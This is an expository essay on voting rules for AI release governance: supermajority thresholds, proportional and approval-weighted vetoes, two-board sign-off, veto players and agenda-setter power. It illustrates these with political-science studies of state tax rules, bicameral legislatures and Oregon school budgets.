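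A threshold can also restrain people who expect to lose power. Arawatari and Ono (2026), in *Optimal Supermajority Threshold for Suspending Fiscal Rules*, model a governing party that may soon leave office and wants to borrow for its own priorities. A spending rule prevents this unless parliament agrees to suspend it. They find that suspension should require more than a simple majority, and that the required majority should be larger when the spending rule is more flexible.

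### Tax increases in American states

The longest record of a threshold that protects the default comes from state taxation in the United States. Sixteen state constitutions require a supermajority in both chambers to raise or impose taxes. *Designing the Tax Supermajority Requirement* (Appleby 2021) dates most of these rules to two waves. California began the first with a tax revolt in 1978, and the second came in the early to mid-1990s. More recently, states have adopted such rules partly to advertise themselves as low-tax states.

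Attitudes to taxation influence both a state's taxes and whether it adopts a supermajority rule for raising them, so comparing states with and without the rule would be misleading. To isolate the rule's effect, Knight (2000), in *Supermajority voting requirements for tax increases*, first compared each state with itself over time, which removes the influence of attitudes that stay constant. The study then used the difficulty of amending each state's constitution as an instrument, meaning something that affects whether a state adopts the rule but should not otherwise affect its taxes. It concluded that the rules had significantly reduced taxes.

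Knight also assumed that states inclined towards high taxes were more likely to adopt the rule, to limit the majority party's control of the agenda. If so, a simple comparison would understate the rule's effect. But Appleby reports that voters tend to approve these rules in tax-averse states, which would make the comparison overstate it.

*The Effect of Supermajority Vote Requirements for Tax Increase in California* (Soomi Lee, 2014) compares California with a synthetic control, a weighted blend of other states chosen to resemble California before Proposition 13 introduced the supermajority rule in 1978. From 1979 to 2008, California's taxes other than property tax averaged $1.44 less per $100 of personal income than the blend's, a gap equivalent to 21% of the tax burden. The effect appeared at once and then weakened. The voting rule may not account for the whole gap, because Proposition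 13 also capped property taxes and disrupted finances across the state.

The effect also faded outside California. Using data from many states, Lee (2018), in *Do States Circumvent Constitutional Supermajority Voting Requirements to Raise Taxes?*, found that the initial effect decays about a decade after enactment. Fee increases did not explain the decay, although both supporters and opponents of the rule had suspected that states were raising fees instead of taxes. In a later summary of this work, Lee (2019) suggested that the rule may become a "symbolic, psychologically pleasing policy".

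Using data from state legislatures between 1970 and 2007, other researchers found that adopting a supermajority rule increased several types of spending (Dongwon Lee, Borcherding and Kang, 2014, *Public Spending and the Paradox of Supermajority Rule*). They propose that a leader who needs more votes must win them by funding more projects in legislators' districts. Legislatures with more districts also tend to spend more, since each district bears only a small part of the cost of its own projects. A follow-up paper, *Supermajority rule and the law of 1/n* (Lee, 2015), found that a supermajority rule strengthens this tendency.

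The most sceptical re-estimate is Hankins (2022), *Revisiting the effect of supermajority requirements on fiscal outcomes*, which covers 1960 to 2008. A standard comparison of states over time again showed lower taxes and spending after states adopted the requirements. But that method assumes adopting states would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest, which was inconsistent with the data. When Hankins matched adopting states with similar ones, the effect was no longer robust.

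California's experience is the best evidence that a threshold can constrain a legislature at first, but the studies do not establish even the direction of the long-run effect. A company should therefore be cautious about assuming that a seven-vote rule will prevent the release of risky models for years, although a legislature has more ways to raise money than a board has to release one particular model. The vote-buying explanation applies more directly to companies. A chief executive who needs the sixth and seventh votes may win them with an extra safeguard, which is what the rule's designers would want, or with a larger budget for a board member's department.

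### A veto in proportion to size

Under a supermajority threshold, a minority one member short of the blocking size cannot block anything. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed a *proportional veto*, under which a group can block a share of the options equal to its share of the voters. For example, a third of the voters can block the third of the options they like least, whatever the other voters want. Moulin showed that this is the most blocking power every group can have if some option must always survive.

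A group of s voters out of n can block an option if the share of all options that every voter in the group prefers to it is greater than 1 − s/n. With nine voters and three options, four voters can block an option that they all rank last, since 2/3 is greater than 5/9. Seven voters can block an option if they all prefer the same alternative to it, since 1/3 is greater than 2/9.

On the nine-member board that failed to leave h, six members rank h last and block it. Seven prefer g to r and block r. Only g remains, and the three members who would rather hold the model back cannot block it. The proportional veto is neutral, so it protects people who hate delay as much as people who fear a release. Its outcome also depends on how the options are counted. A group that can block a third of the options can stop a general release when it is one of three options, but not when four of six options are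 slightly different versions of it.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to *collective consent*, where a group decides which options are acceptable and somebody else later chooses among them. Each voter rates the options and marks those they accept. The group may then consent to all, some or none of the options. If used unchanged, Moulin's veto can leave a single option that nobody accepts, even when nearly everyone accepts nearly all the others.

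Their first remedy, the *disapproval veto core*, adds the condition that voters cannot help block an option they accept. If the six members who rank g first would also accept r, they can no longer help block r, and both r and g receive consent. But this rule can approve options with hardly any support, because scattered opponents may not agree on enough better options to form a blocking group.

The version that Dong and colleagues prefer, the *approval-weighted veto core*, measures a group against the number of people who accept the option instead of the whole electorate. A group of s objectors facing n − s supporters can then block a share s/(n − s) of the options. No option passes unless at least half the voters accept it. For a board of nine, the blocking shares are:

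| Objectors | Proportional veto | Approval-weighted veto |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 13% |
| 2 | 22% | 29% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 44% | 80% |

A safety committee of three can block g under the approval-weighted rule, but falls just short under the proportional one, if its members all rank g last and find it unacceptable while the other six voters accept it. Three colleagues who cannot accept further delay could block h in the same way. If the remaining three voters reject r, no option receives consent and the company still needs a default.

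Dong and colleagues compared these rules on five datasets: 319 cases in which people ranked four AI-generated answers to ethical questions, nine surveys from political elections, 60 cases built from a survey on who should receive donated kidneys, 60 on how self-driving cars should behave, and 600 artificial elections. The disapproval veto core included at least one option that most voters rejected in 52 of the 319 AI cases, and in every political, kidney and driving case. In the political surveys, the least popular option in the core typically had the approval of only 4% of voters.

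A plain majority threshold made the opposite mistake in 50 of the AI cases and 37 of the kidney cases, accepting an option that some minority could have blocked under the disapproval veto core. The approval-weighted rule never made either mistake, as its theorems guarantee. It also let through about as many options as the majority threshold, so the extra protection for minorities did not make the group much more restrictive in these data.

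But the approval-weighted rule still accepts inferior options when a better one is available. In 175 of the AI cases there was at least one answer that everybody accepted, and in most of these the rule also allowed answers that some people rejected. Dong and colleagues fix this by adding a round of pairwise comparisons, which in these data often left only options that everyone accepted.

All these results assume that voters report their views truthfully, but the rule gives them a reason not to. A board member who would accept a general release but prefers a restricted one gains blocking power by calling the general release unacceptable.

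## Requiring two bodies to agree

A company can require an ordinary majority in each of two groups instead of more votes from one group. This is the simplest kind of *multi-party sign-off*, a requirement that several bodies each approve an action before it goes ahead. The best-studied form is the two-chamber legislature, which exists in about a third of the world's countries. Testa's *Bicameralism* surveys 35 democracies, of which 25 have a second chamber. In 15 of these, the second chamber can amend bills, and in the other ten it can only accept or reject them. A body that signs off on a model release usually has only this weaker power.

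### Two boards on one scale

Suppose a company rates access to a model from 0 (withheld) to 10 (general release), with restricted releases to more and more customers in between. A safety board has three members, whose favourite levels are 2, 3 and 5. A business board has three members, whose favourites are 4, 6 and 9. Each member prefers levels closer to their favourite, and any change of level needs two votes on each board.

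On a single scale, each board votes as its median member does, so only the medians, 3 and 6, matter. If the level is now 4, the safety board rejects any increase and the business board rejects any decrease. The same happens at every level from 3 to 6, so this range is the core. Levels outside it do not last. If the company is holding the model back at 0, the safety board will accept any level below 6 and the business board will accept any release. They will settle between 3 and 6, at a level that depends largely on who makes the proposals.

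If all six sat on one board and needed four votes, only the levels from 4 to 5 would be safe from change. Splitting them into two boards widens that range, and the range grows with the gap between the two boards' medians. If the medians are the same, the second board changes nothing. Testa therefore calls a second chamber that represents the same voters as the first "at best irrelevant".

The rule makes it as hard to reverse a release as to end a delay. Suppose the level is 5 when somebody discovers a new danger, and every member's favourite level falls by 1. The safety board's median is now 2 and the business board's is 5. The business board is content with 5, so the level stays there, even though all six members have become more cautious. A company can avoid this by requiring both boards' agreement only for moves towards openness and letting either board lower the level alone. But then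 the safety board can always enforce its favourite level, and the business board has no bargaining power.

### Breaking a cycle

When the options lie on a single scale, even one board has a level that no other level can beat. Hammond and Miller (1987), in *The Core of the Constitution*, studied the harder case of groups that would cycle under simple majority rule. They showed that a second chamber and an executive veto both tend to create stability, while a power to override the veto tends to undermine it.

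A board of six is enough to see how. Two members rank the options h, r, g (hold back, restricted release, general release), two rank them r, g, h, and two rank them g, h, r. If four votes carry a proposal, h beats r, r beats g and g beats h. Now divide the six into two boards of three and require two votes on each:

| First board | Second board | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One member with each ranking | One member with each ranking | The cycle remains |
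| Two with h, r, g; one with r, g, h | One with r, g, h; two with g, h, r | h beats r, and nothing beats h or g |

In the first division the boards are copies of each other, so any four members who could win on the single board also have two votes on each of the new ones. In the second division, the first board prefers both h and r to g, and the second board prefers g to both, so they can agree only on a change from r to h. If the company starts at h, it stays there. Four of the six members still prefer g, but three of them sit on the second board, so they have only one vote on the first. Adding a second board creates stability by making some majorities powerless, and it can do so only if the two boards differ enough.

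The same thing can happen when a policy has two dimensions, such as the number of customers and the strictness of the filters. If six members each have a favourite point on a plane, a line through two of those points may leave two of the other four on each side. From any policy off such a line, the two members on the line and the two on its far side all gain by moving to the nearest point on it. A single board usually has several such lines that do not all meet in one point, so for any policy there are four members who prefer another.

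With two boards, those four must include two members from each. They always do if each board has one member on the line and one on each side of it. If only one line divides both boards this way, part of that line forms a core, and the remaining conflict is between one pivotal member of each board over where along the line policy should sit. If all the lines divide both boards this way, policy can keep cycling.

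Brennan and Hamlin (1992) argued in *Bicameralism and Majoritarian Equilibrium* that the result extends to any number of dimensions, but that now looks too strong. If members prefer the policy closest to their favourite, two bodies almost never have a core in three or more dimensions. A release policy easily has that many, since the company also chooses how long to test the model and which uses to permit. Two boards may then leave every policy open to change, but they still reduce the number of changes that can pass.

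### Number, distance and unity

A *veto player* is a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the default. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, measures stability by how many policies all the veto players prefer to the default, instead of asking whether a core exists. The fewer such policies there are, the harder the default is to change, and any change that does happen will be small. Adding a veto player can only remove policies from this set. Moving the veto players further apart usually shrinks it too.

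The third influence is each body's internal unity. A united body accepts only policies that are closer to its favourite than the default is, but a divided one may accept more, because different majorities can form behind different proposals. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, gives a limit for bodies that vote by simple majority. If the default lies at distance d from the body's centre, every policy the body could accept lies within d + 2r of that centre, where r is the radius of the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the members into two halves. If d is 4 and r is 0.5, the body might accept policies up to 5 units from its centre.

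Unity has the opposite effect when a body needs a supermajority, because like-minded members reach seven votes of nine more easily than divided ones. Absences also make approval harder if a rule counts all members rather than only those present. If a three-member committee needs two votes and one member is absent, the other two must agree.

Tsebelis's most striking example is the European Union. Until 1987, its governments in practice took decisions unanimously, so each was a veto player. The Single European Act introduced qualified majority voting, which lets a large enough majority outvote the rest. Hundreds of laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years. The new rule was probably not the only cause, since governments that agreed to give up their vetoes must already have wanted much of this legislation.

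When veto players cannot agree, someone else often decides. Tsebelis argues that courts and officials have more freedom to interpret a law when several bodies must agree to correct them, and notes that the European Court of Justice made its most important decisions while the unanimity rule was in force. On the company's scale, the staff who apply the access policy could interpret it as anything from 3 to 6, and at least one board would always refuse to overrule them. Two cautious boards may therefore give the executives they supervise a good deal of power.

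As with a supermajority threshold, whether this stability is good depends on the default, and Tsebelis takes no side. If the default is a model that already has a dangerous flaw and millions of users, each additional required approval makes the flaw harder to fix.

### A signature that adds nothing

If the company adds an ethics panel whose favourite level is 5 and requires its consent as well, the same changes can pass as before, because any move that suits both the safety board at 3 and the business board at 6 also suits a panel between them. Tsebelis calls this *absorption*, meaning that a veto player whose preferences lie within the range of the others does not affect which changes can pass.

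The rule holds in any number of dimensions. Suppose every existing veto player prefers some policy x to the default, but the new one prefers the default. The line halfway between x and the default, at right angles to the line joining them, then separates the existing veto players from the new one. (With more dimensions, it becomes a plane.) So the new one cannot lie in the area that the others span. If a new body has several members and all of them lie inside that area, each will support any change the existing bodies support.

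Counting signatures on a form can therefore be misleading. To count vetoes, Tsebelis lists the bodies that formally have one, replaces a body with its factions if the same coalition always controls it, and strikes out any that the others absorb. In France, the count can change while the constitution stays the same. The president can refuse to sign government ordinances, but this hardly matters when the president and the parliamentary majority belong to the same camp. When a right-wing majority governed under the Socialist president François Mitterrand, he refused to sign, and the government had to pass the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws.

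Boards with shared members raise the same problem in an extreme form. Suppose two boards of seven have five members in common, and each decides by simple majority. If at least four of the shared members vote the same way, they decide the result on both boards, so the boards can differ only if the shared members split three to two. OpenAI is open to this criticism because most of its foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

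Buchanan and Tullock made a related point about voters. Their chapter *The Bicameral Legislature* imagines nine people, three each from labour, property and trade, and two houses with three representatives each. Each representative answers to a majority of a three-person district. If both houses have one district for each interest, 27 different groups of four people can control the legislature. If each district of the second house instead contains one person from each interest, only nine such groups can, because the four people must also form majorities in two of these mixed districts.

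So how a company chooses its second body matters more than having one. If the same people appoint both bodies, or one appoints the other, requiring the second body's agreement will probably add little. An absorbed body, whose veto currently adds no constraint, may still be worth keeping as insurance, because its veto starts to matter when the others change. It may also notice mistakes that the others missed. The theory ignores this benefit because it treats every disagreement as a difference in preferences.

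### Laboratory tests

Nobody can calculate the core of a real parliament, because legislators' exact preferences are unknown. In a laboratory, experimenters can create preferences by paying people different amounts for different outcomes. Miller, Hammond and Kile (1996), in *Bicameralism and the Core*, did this with groups of six who chose among five options. The core, which is the outcome the theory predicts, was either option A or option D, depending on how the experimenters divided the players into chambers. The groups chose A in six of the seven sessions where it was the core, and D in nine of the eleven where D was. The division clearly affected the outcome, but the experiment had no single-chamber group for comparison.

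In *The Institutional Effect on Majority Rule Instability*, Bottom, Eavey and colleagues (2000) compared decisions made by one chamber with decisions made by two. They recruited 240 students and divided them into forty groups of six, each of which had to choose a point on a plane. Every group had the same six sets of preferences and the same default. In ten groups, any four votes could pass a proposal. The other thirty were split into two chambers of three, and a proposal needed two votes in each. Members could talk freely and pass as many proposals as they liked until they voted to stop, but they could not reveal how much money they stood to earn.

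| Chambers | Core | Spread of final policies, left to right (standard deviation) | Proposals passed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players 1, 3, 6 and players 2, 4, 5 | Yes | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| Players 1, 4, 6 and players 2, 3, 5 | Yes | 12.7 | 2.2 |
| Players 1, 3, 5 and players 2, 4, 6 | No | about 29 | 2.6 |
| One chamber | No | 40.0 | 3.3 |

Fifteen of the twenty groups with a core ended in the region the theory predicted. One two-chamber group without a core passed six proposals and went through the same cycle twice. Bottom and colleagues conclude that a second chamber reduces instability when it creates a core, "but not otherwise". Their samples were small, and the difference between the two-chamber groups without a core and the groups in the table's first row was significant only at the 10% level. The single-chamber groups' outcomes were hardly more scattered vertically than the others'.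 The effect appeared mainly horizontally, the direction in which the two predicted cores were separated.

The division into chambers also determined who profited. When players 4 and 5 sat together, they could block anything in their chamber, and player 4 earned an average of $10.81. When the experimenters separated them, player 4's average fell to $1.42 and player 2's rose from $1.86 to $9.17, although nobody's preferences or voting rights had changed. A chief executive who assigns nine people to two committees could influence a release decision just as strongly, while attracting much less attention than an open change to the voting rule would.

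The students had trouble finding a core policy. They usually began by settling one dimension at a time, which could not reach a core because both cores lay diagonally from the default. In one group the two pivotal players bargained so aggressively that the group rejected nineteen proposals and never considered one near the core. Groups that talked more came closer to it. In real legislatures the chambers meet separately, which Bottom and colleagues expected to strengthen the effect. Meeting separately might also make good compromises harder to find, because the chambers would talk to each other less.

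### Lawmaking and budgets

The best-known test in real legislatures is *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (Tsebelis 1999), which counted significant labour laws in sixteen European countries. Governments passed fewer of these laws when their veto players were further apart ideologically, even after allowing for how long each government lasted and how much it differed from its predecessor. The relationship was stronger in coalitions that needed every party's votes for a majority, as we would expect if the need for consent slows lawmaking.

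But most of the veto players in this study were coalition parties. An upper house counted only if it had a veto and a different make-up from the lower house. Testa sees the same limit in the wider literature, where many studies link veto players to inertia in taxes, deficits and labour law but offer "only indirect" evidence on second chambers. A safety committee also differs from a coalition party, which can threaten to bring down the government if it loses an argument.

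Research on deficits and inflation supports the claim that vetoes protect the status quo. Tsebelis cites Robert Franzese's finding that countries with many veto players tend to keep their existing deficits, whether high, as in Italy, or low, as in Switzerland. Daniel Treisman found a similar pattern for inflation in 87 countries. Federal systems seemed to preserve low inflation in rich countries and high inflation in poorer ones. Testa reviews research by William Heller, who found that deficits tend to be lower when the two chambers of a legislature differ politically. One explanation is that neither side wants to approve popular spending that the other might take credit for.

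Other findings fit the theory less well. David Mayhew found in 1991 that the United States passed about as many significant laws when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency as when one party controlled both. Tsebelis replies that the Senate needs 60 votes of 100 to end a filibuster, so the minority party nearly always has a veto and divided government makes little difference. This is plausible, but it means the theory's predictions depend heavily on how one counts vetoes.

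Law & Liberty's *Testing the Logic of Veto Points* goes further and argues that a second chamber need not reduce the number of laws, because it blocks some bills but also introduces its own. Four American states have changed their number of chambers. Georgia, Pennsylvania and Vermont passed more laws on average after they added a second chamber, though Georgia's increase was not statistically significant. Nebraska passed more after it abolished one. Four states over 150 years prove very little, and the article does not claim otherwise. Its argument is also weaker for a body that can only approve or refuse proposals, since such a body adds none of its own to offset those it blocks.

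A second chamber may not cause all the effects credited to it. Cutrone and McCarty (2008), in *Does Bicameralism Matter?*, point out that second chambers often come with other features, such as different terms of office and supermajority requirements. If the American Senate slows legislation, the filibuster may be a bigger cause than the existence of two chambers. A company that copied only the second chamber might then not get the effect it wanted.

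The most direct recent evidence comes from *Bicameralism and Policy Responsiveness to Public Opinion* (2023), which compared welfare and immigration policy in fourteen democracies and found that governments respond more to shifts in opinion where one chamber dominates. Within Belgium, policy became more responsive after a reform took power away from the Senate. Requiring two bodies to agree on an AI release could similarly make the decision less responsive to outside pressure, which could help when customers are impatient for the release but do harm when an accident has alarmed the public.

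Researchers can study only the chambers that exist, and the strongest ones tend to disappear. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) found that restrictive veto institutions are more likely to lose their powers or be abolished unless their make-up consistently matches that of the other chamber. Denmark, Sweden and New Zealand all abolished their second chambers in the twentieth century. If the vetoes that survive are mostly those that seldom obstruct the other chamber, studies of surviving chambers will underestimate what a determined second body can do and overestimate how long it is likely to last.

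### The power to delay

The political scientist William Riker defended second chambers in 1992 because they slow decisions down. He argued that if one policy could beat all the others in a majority vote, two chambers would find it. If every policy would lose to some other, the need for a second majority would delay the decision until the members found something they could agree on. As evidence, Riker contrasted twentieth-century policy in Britain, where one chamber dominates, with policy in the United States. Bottom and colleagues call such evidence "suggestive at best", since the two countries differ in so many other ways.

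Tsebelis thinks the argument is wrong as well as incomplete, because two chambers allow many possible outcomes rather than picking out a single best one. Riker also held that a second chamber makes no difference when there is only one dimension. That is true if the medians are the same, but with medians at 3 and 6 the second board does make a difference. Waiting can also fail to produce any change. Testa reports a model by Abhinay Muthoo and Kenneth Shepsle in which the default is the only policy both chambers will accept, although a single chamber would have replaced it with something better.

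A body can also have the power to delay a bill but not to refuse it. This is a *suspensory veto*, and the British House of Lords is the standard example. The Lords cannot permanently block most bills that the elected House of Commons wants, but Tsebelis notes that they have killed bills by delaying them until an election, after which the government abandoned them. The possibility of delay also gives the Commons a reason to make concessions beforehand.

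The size of the concession that a delaying body can win depends on how much the other side minds waiting. Suppose a chief executive values a general release today at 100, a restricted release today at 80 and no release at 0, and loses 10 for every month of waiting. A safety committee can delay the general release by three months but cannot stop it. After the delay, the general release is worth only 70, so the chief executive will accept the restricted release now. If the chief executive loses only 5 a month, the general release is still worth 85 after three months, and the chief executive will wait. A suspensory veto is therefore most powerful when the company is in a hurry. It is a poor defence against a danger that will be just as serious three months later, unless the committee can use the delay to demonstrate the danger to others.

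Delay can weaken the reviewers instead. Facchini and Testa (2016), in *Corruption and Bicameral Reforms*, analysed lawmakers who face a hard deadline and a lobby whose interests conflict with the voters'. A second chamber makes a bill less likely to pass in time, which can reduce the lawmakers' bargaining power against the lobby. The effect on a release committee would depend on what happens by default. If the model can't be released until everyone has signed, a deadline puts pressure on the company. If the model is released unless someone objects in time, the deadline puts pressure on the reviewers, and a second round of review leaves each of them with fewer days.

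*Rethinking Bicameral Strength* (2013) finds that the usual two measures of a chamber's strength, its formal powers and how far its membership differs from the other chamber's, are inadequate for recent British politics. Strength also depends on legitimacy, meaning how widely people accept the chamber's right to intervene. The House of Lords can hardly use even its limited powers if the public thinks it has no right to. Similarly, a safety committee that can only recommend a delay might be hard to ignore if staff and customers trust it. An obscure committee might never dare to use its veto.

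### From parliaments to release committees

Mueller (2024), in *Bicameralism*, lists five respects in which second chambers vary. A typical lab committee sits near the weak end of most of them:

| | Second chamber | Lab safety committee |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Often dozens or hundreds of members, many of them elected | A handful of people, appointed by a board |
| Powers | Usually set by a constitution | Set by a charter or policy that the company or its owner can often change |
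| Congruence with the first body | Varies with elections | Depends on who makes the appointments |
| Legitimacy | Comes from voters, regions or tradition | Comes mostly from the members' reputations |
| Professionalism | Often full-time, with a staff | Often part-time, with little or no staff |

The logical results carry over best to AI oversight, because they depend only on preferences and voting rules. If two boards have medians at 3 and 6, no level between them can be changed, whether the members are senators or engineers. Tsebelis's approximation of a body by a single point works well for large parliaments, since the yolk usually shrinks as members are added. It needs more care with small committees, because a committee of three can be less predictable than a chamber of 400. The three-member chambers in the laboratory experiments are closer in size to AI oversight boards than parliaments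 are.

The statistics on laws and budgets apply least to AI oversight. They come from permanent institutions that deal with the same questions every year, in public, and whose members answer to voters or parties. Legislators have to explain blocking a popular bill and may lose an election for approving a bad one. Members of a committee that meets in private face neither pressure, though they do have to consider whether the board will reappoint them. The committee may also review a particular model only once.

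Legislators can also call outside witnesses, read the newspapers and hear from constituents about a bill whose text is public. A release committee usually learns about a model from the company that wants to release it. In the experiment by Bottom and colleagues, every player had a chart showing what each policy was worth to them, but committee members have to estimate how dangerous a release would be, largely from tests the company designed and ran. Even members who hold a veto and have very different priorities from the chief executive may approve a model they would have stopped had they seen the results the company left out.

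## Gatekeepers, proposers and the default outcome

A safety committee can have any of three powers over a release: keeping a proposal off the agenda, writing the proposal that others must take or leave, and rejecting the final result. These powers lead to different outcomes even when everyone's preferences stay the same, though people tend to call all of them a veto.

### Three powers on one scale

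Suppose access to a model again runs from 0 (held back) to 10 (fully open). A company's board decides by majority, and the board's median member favours 7. The company's safety committee favours 3. Everyone prefers levels closer to their favourite and says yes when indifferent. The model stays at 0 by default.

Suppose first that the committee is only a *gatekeeper*, a body that decides whether a proposal can be considered for adoption. If the committee lets the question through, the board can amend the proposal freely and will settle on 7. That is four steps from the committee's favourite, while 0 is only three steps away, so the committee keeps the question off the agenda.

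If the committee can instead reject the final result, the board has to choose a level the committee will accept. The highest such level is 6, which is as far from 3 as 0 is. If the committee is the *agenda setter*, the body that chooses which proposal the others vote on, it proposes 3. The board accepts because it prefers 3 to 0.

| The committee's only power | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
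| None | The board picks its favourite | 7 |
| Keeping the question off the agenda | The committee never lets the board vote | 0 |
| Rejecting the final result | The board goes as high as the committee will accept | 6 |
| Making a take-it-or-leave-it proposal | The committee proposes its favourite | 3 |

The committee and the board's median member would both prefer 4 to the gatekeeper's result of 0, but the board cannot promise to stop at 4 once it has the question in front of it. In 2006, Christophe Crombez, Tim Groseclose and Keith Krehbiel raised this as an objection to gatekeeping in general. They showed that giving the same body an ordinary veto instead is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it helps somebody and hurts nobody. Here the veto moves the result from 0 to 6, which is no worse for the committee and much better for the board.

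They also looked for written gatekeeping rights in governments around the world and found them rare or nonexistent. A group that designs its own rules may adopt one to save time, since a board cannot consider every idea. That is a reasonable ground for gatekeeping on minor proposals but a poor one when the decision is whether to release a powerful model.

Whoever sets a meeting's agenda can act as a gatekeeper, and this power does not always favour caution. Suppose the model is already at 6 when an accident persuades most of the board that it should be at 2. The default is now 6, and a chief executive who controls the board's agenda can keep the model there by never scheduling the vote.

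### Why the last move matters

Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, used the difference between early and late powers to explain why committees in the US Congress are so influential. A committee that sends a bill to the full chamber may get "rolled", meaning the chamber amends the bill into something the committee likes less than the existing law. Shepsle and Weingast credit this point to Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay, who published it in 1983.

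A three-member board choosing between holding back (h), a restricted release (r) and a general release (g) shows how this works:

| Member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | r | h | g |
| Finance | g | r | h |
| Product | g | h | r |

Only the safety member can put a release on the agenda, but the others can amend the proposal. If safety proposes r, finance and product change it to g and pass it. Safety foresees this and proposes nothing, so the result is h, although safety and finance both prefer r to h.

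If safety also has a veto at the end, a vote to amend r to g becomes in effect a vote for h, because safety will reject g. Finance prefers r to h, so it votes against the amendment even though it likes g best. To an outsider, finance would seem to be deferring to safety's expertise. Shepsle and Weingast argue that much of the deference people observe in Congress is a response to this kind of veto.

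Others can also use the final veto against the person who holds it. Product prefers h to r, so it has a reason to propose g and let safety reject it. This works if finance cannot risk voting against g, perhaps because it has promised customers a general release. Shepsle and Weingast call such a proposal a "killer amendment".

Shepsle and Weingast located the final veto in Congress in conference committees, which reconcile the House and Senate versions of a bill. Conference members could refuse to agree on a final text, and almost all of them came from the committees that had handled the bill. By Shepsle and Weingast's figures, only 14 of roughly 2,570 conference members from 1981 to 1983 came from elsewhere. Conferences have since become uncommon, so they cannot be the main source of committee power in Congress today, but the same logic applies wherever a body reviews a proposal a second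 time.

A committee with no say over the final version of a proposal has to rely on other people's goodwill or fear. When Senator James Buckley of New York tried to shrink a large public-works bill, the only result was the loss of a project in New York. A committee can punish people this way only if it has favours to withhold and frequent chances to withhold them. A safety committee usually has neither. If a lab consults the committee about a training plan but gives it no say over the finished model, the committee will have little influence on the release.

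Having the last move also makes it important who sits on the committee. Shepsle and Weingast point out that committee vetoes can cancel out even dramatic changes in the wider chamber, while new members on a single committee can shift policy. They cite the Federal Trade Commission, which changed direction in the 1970s after the membership of its Senate oversight committee changed. At a lab, replacing two members of a three-person safety committee could matter more than replacing half the board.

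### How a harsh default helps the proposer

Usually the lab's executives write the proposal and the committee approves or rejects it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed this arrangement for local public spending. In their model, an official who wants the largest possible budget makes a single proposal, and if voters reject it, spending falls to a level fixed by law.

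A committee with favourite c and a default d below it will accept anything up to 2c − d. Suppose the executives favour 9, the committee favours 3 and the default is 0. The committee will accept anything up to 2 × 3 − 0 = 6, so the executives propose 6 and get it. If the default is 2, the committee will accept nothing above 2 × 3 − 2 = 4.

| Default | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 |
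| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 |

If the default is above 3, it stands, because the committee refuses any increase and the executives have no reason to propose a decrease. The committee therefore does best when the default is the level it prefers. A default of 0 gives the committee the same result as a default of 6, even though 0 looks like the strictest safety rule. With a default of 0, the executives can threaten the committee with an outcome it dislikes, and the worse that outcome is, the more the committee will concede.

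A committee that favours 3 would therefore be better off if the lab could release the model at level 2 without asking anyone. Romer and Rosenthal call the equivalent result for taxes "seemingly perverse": most voters may be better off when officials can impose some tax without their approval, because voters can then reject a larger budget without losing the service entirely.

They give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive a new one voters will accept. Yet under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the department would choose the same new bridge whatever the condition of the old one, if replacing it is worthwhile. When the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a design even though every voter would prefer a cheaper one.

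In 1976 Congress was considering a law that would have required federal programmes to be reviewed from a base of zero at least every five years. Its supporters wanted to eliminate waste. Romer and Rosenthal warned that it could increase agencies' power over programmes that most legislators wanted to keep, since nobody would want those budgets to fall to zero.

The harsh default does no harm if the committee's favourite is 0, as it might be for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or if the committee writes the proposal. With a default of 0, the committee can propose 3 and the executives will accept it, whereas with a default of 4 the executives would refuse anything lower. So a harsh default strengthens whoever makes the proposal, and at both OpenAI and Anthropic that is management.

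A stricter voting rule inside the committee can offset some of the damage. Suppose its three members favour 2, 3 and 5, and the default is 0. They will accept levels up to 4, 6 and 10. The executives can get 6 if two votes are enough, but only 4 if all three members must agree. The median member, who favours 3, is therefore better off when a more cautious colleague has a veto.

It also helps the committee if the executives do not know its limits. Suppose they think its favourite is equally likely to be 2 or 3, and the default is again 0. A proposal of 4 is sure to pass and is five steps from the executives' favourite. A proposal of 6 is only three steps away, but it passes half the time, and if it fails the outcome is 0, which is nine steps away. Proposing 6 therefore leaves them six steps away on average, so they propose 4. But if they can return with a second proposal, they may as well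 try 6 first.

That possibility matters because the basic model allows one offer and no bargaining. A real committee can make a counter-proposal, or refuse 6 today so that the executives ask for less next time.

### School budgets in Oregon

The model predicts that a lower default will lead to higher spending, and Oregon offered an unusually good test. Its constitution let each school district raise an amount based on its 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year, without a vote. Anything more required a referendum. The amount was zero in many districts and too small to keep the schools open in others. Officials could not change this default, which depended on decisions made half a century earlier.

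Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on their budgets in 1971. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per student to open its schools. Where the default appeared to voters to fall just below this figure, officials proposed budgets 14.3% higher than where it appeared to fall just above, after allowing for income, tax costs and family size. Some districts that failed to pass a budget did close their schools for months, though this seldom happened.

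The districts could also try again after a defeat, which a single-offer model leaves out. All 111 eventually passed a budget, 69 of them at the first vote. Of the 42 that lost the first vote, only ten cut their proposal by more than 2%, although the theory predicted that officials would start high and then lower their demands. Sixteen put forward the same budget again, and three asked for slightly more.

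Ladha and colleagues suggest that officials expected more supporters to vote the next time, and that some opponents might change their minds as the schools came closer to shutting. They cite a Michigan district where an identical budget passed on the second vote after more women with school-age children turned out. A safety committee that rejects a proposal may likewise face the same one a month later, when customers are waiting and it is harder to refuse.

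Oregon then changed the default with a "safety net" that from 1987 to 1990 guaranteed districts at least the previous year's budget in dollar terms. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) found that it sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between districts, because the same state changed its rule and the proposers' advantage shrank as predicted.

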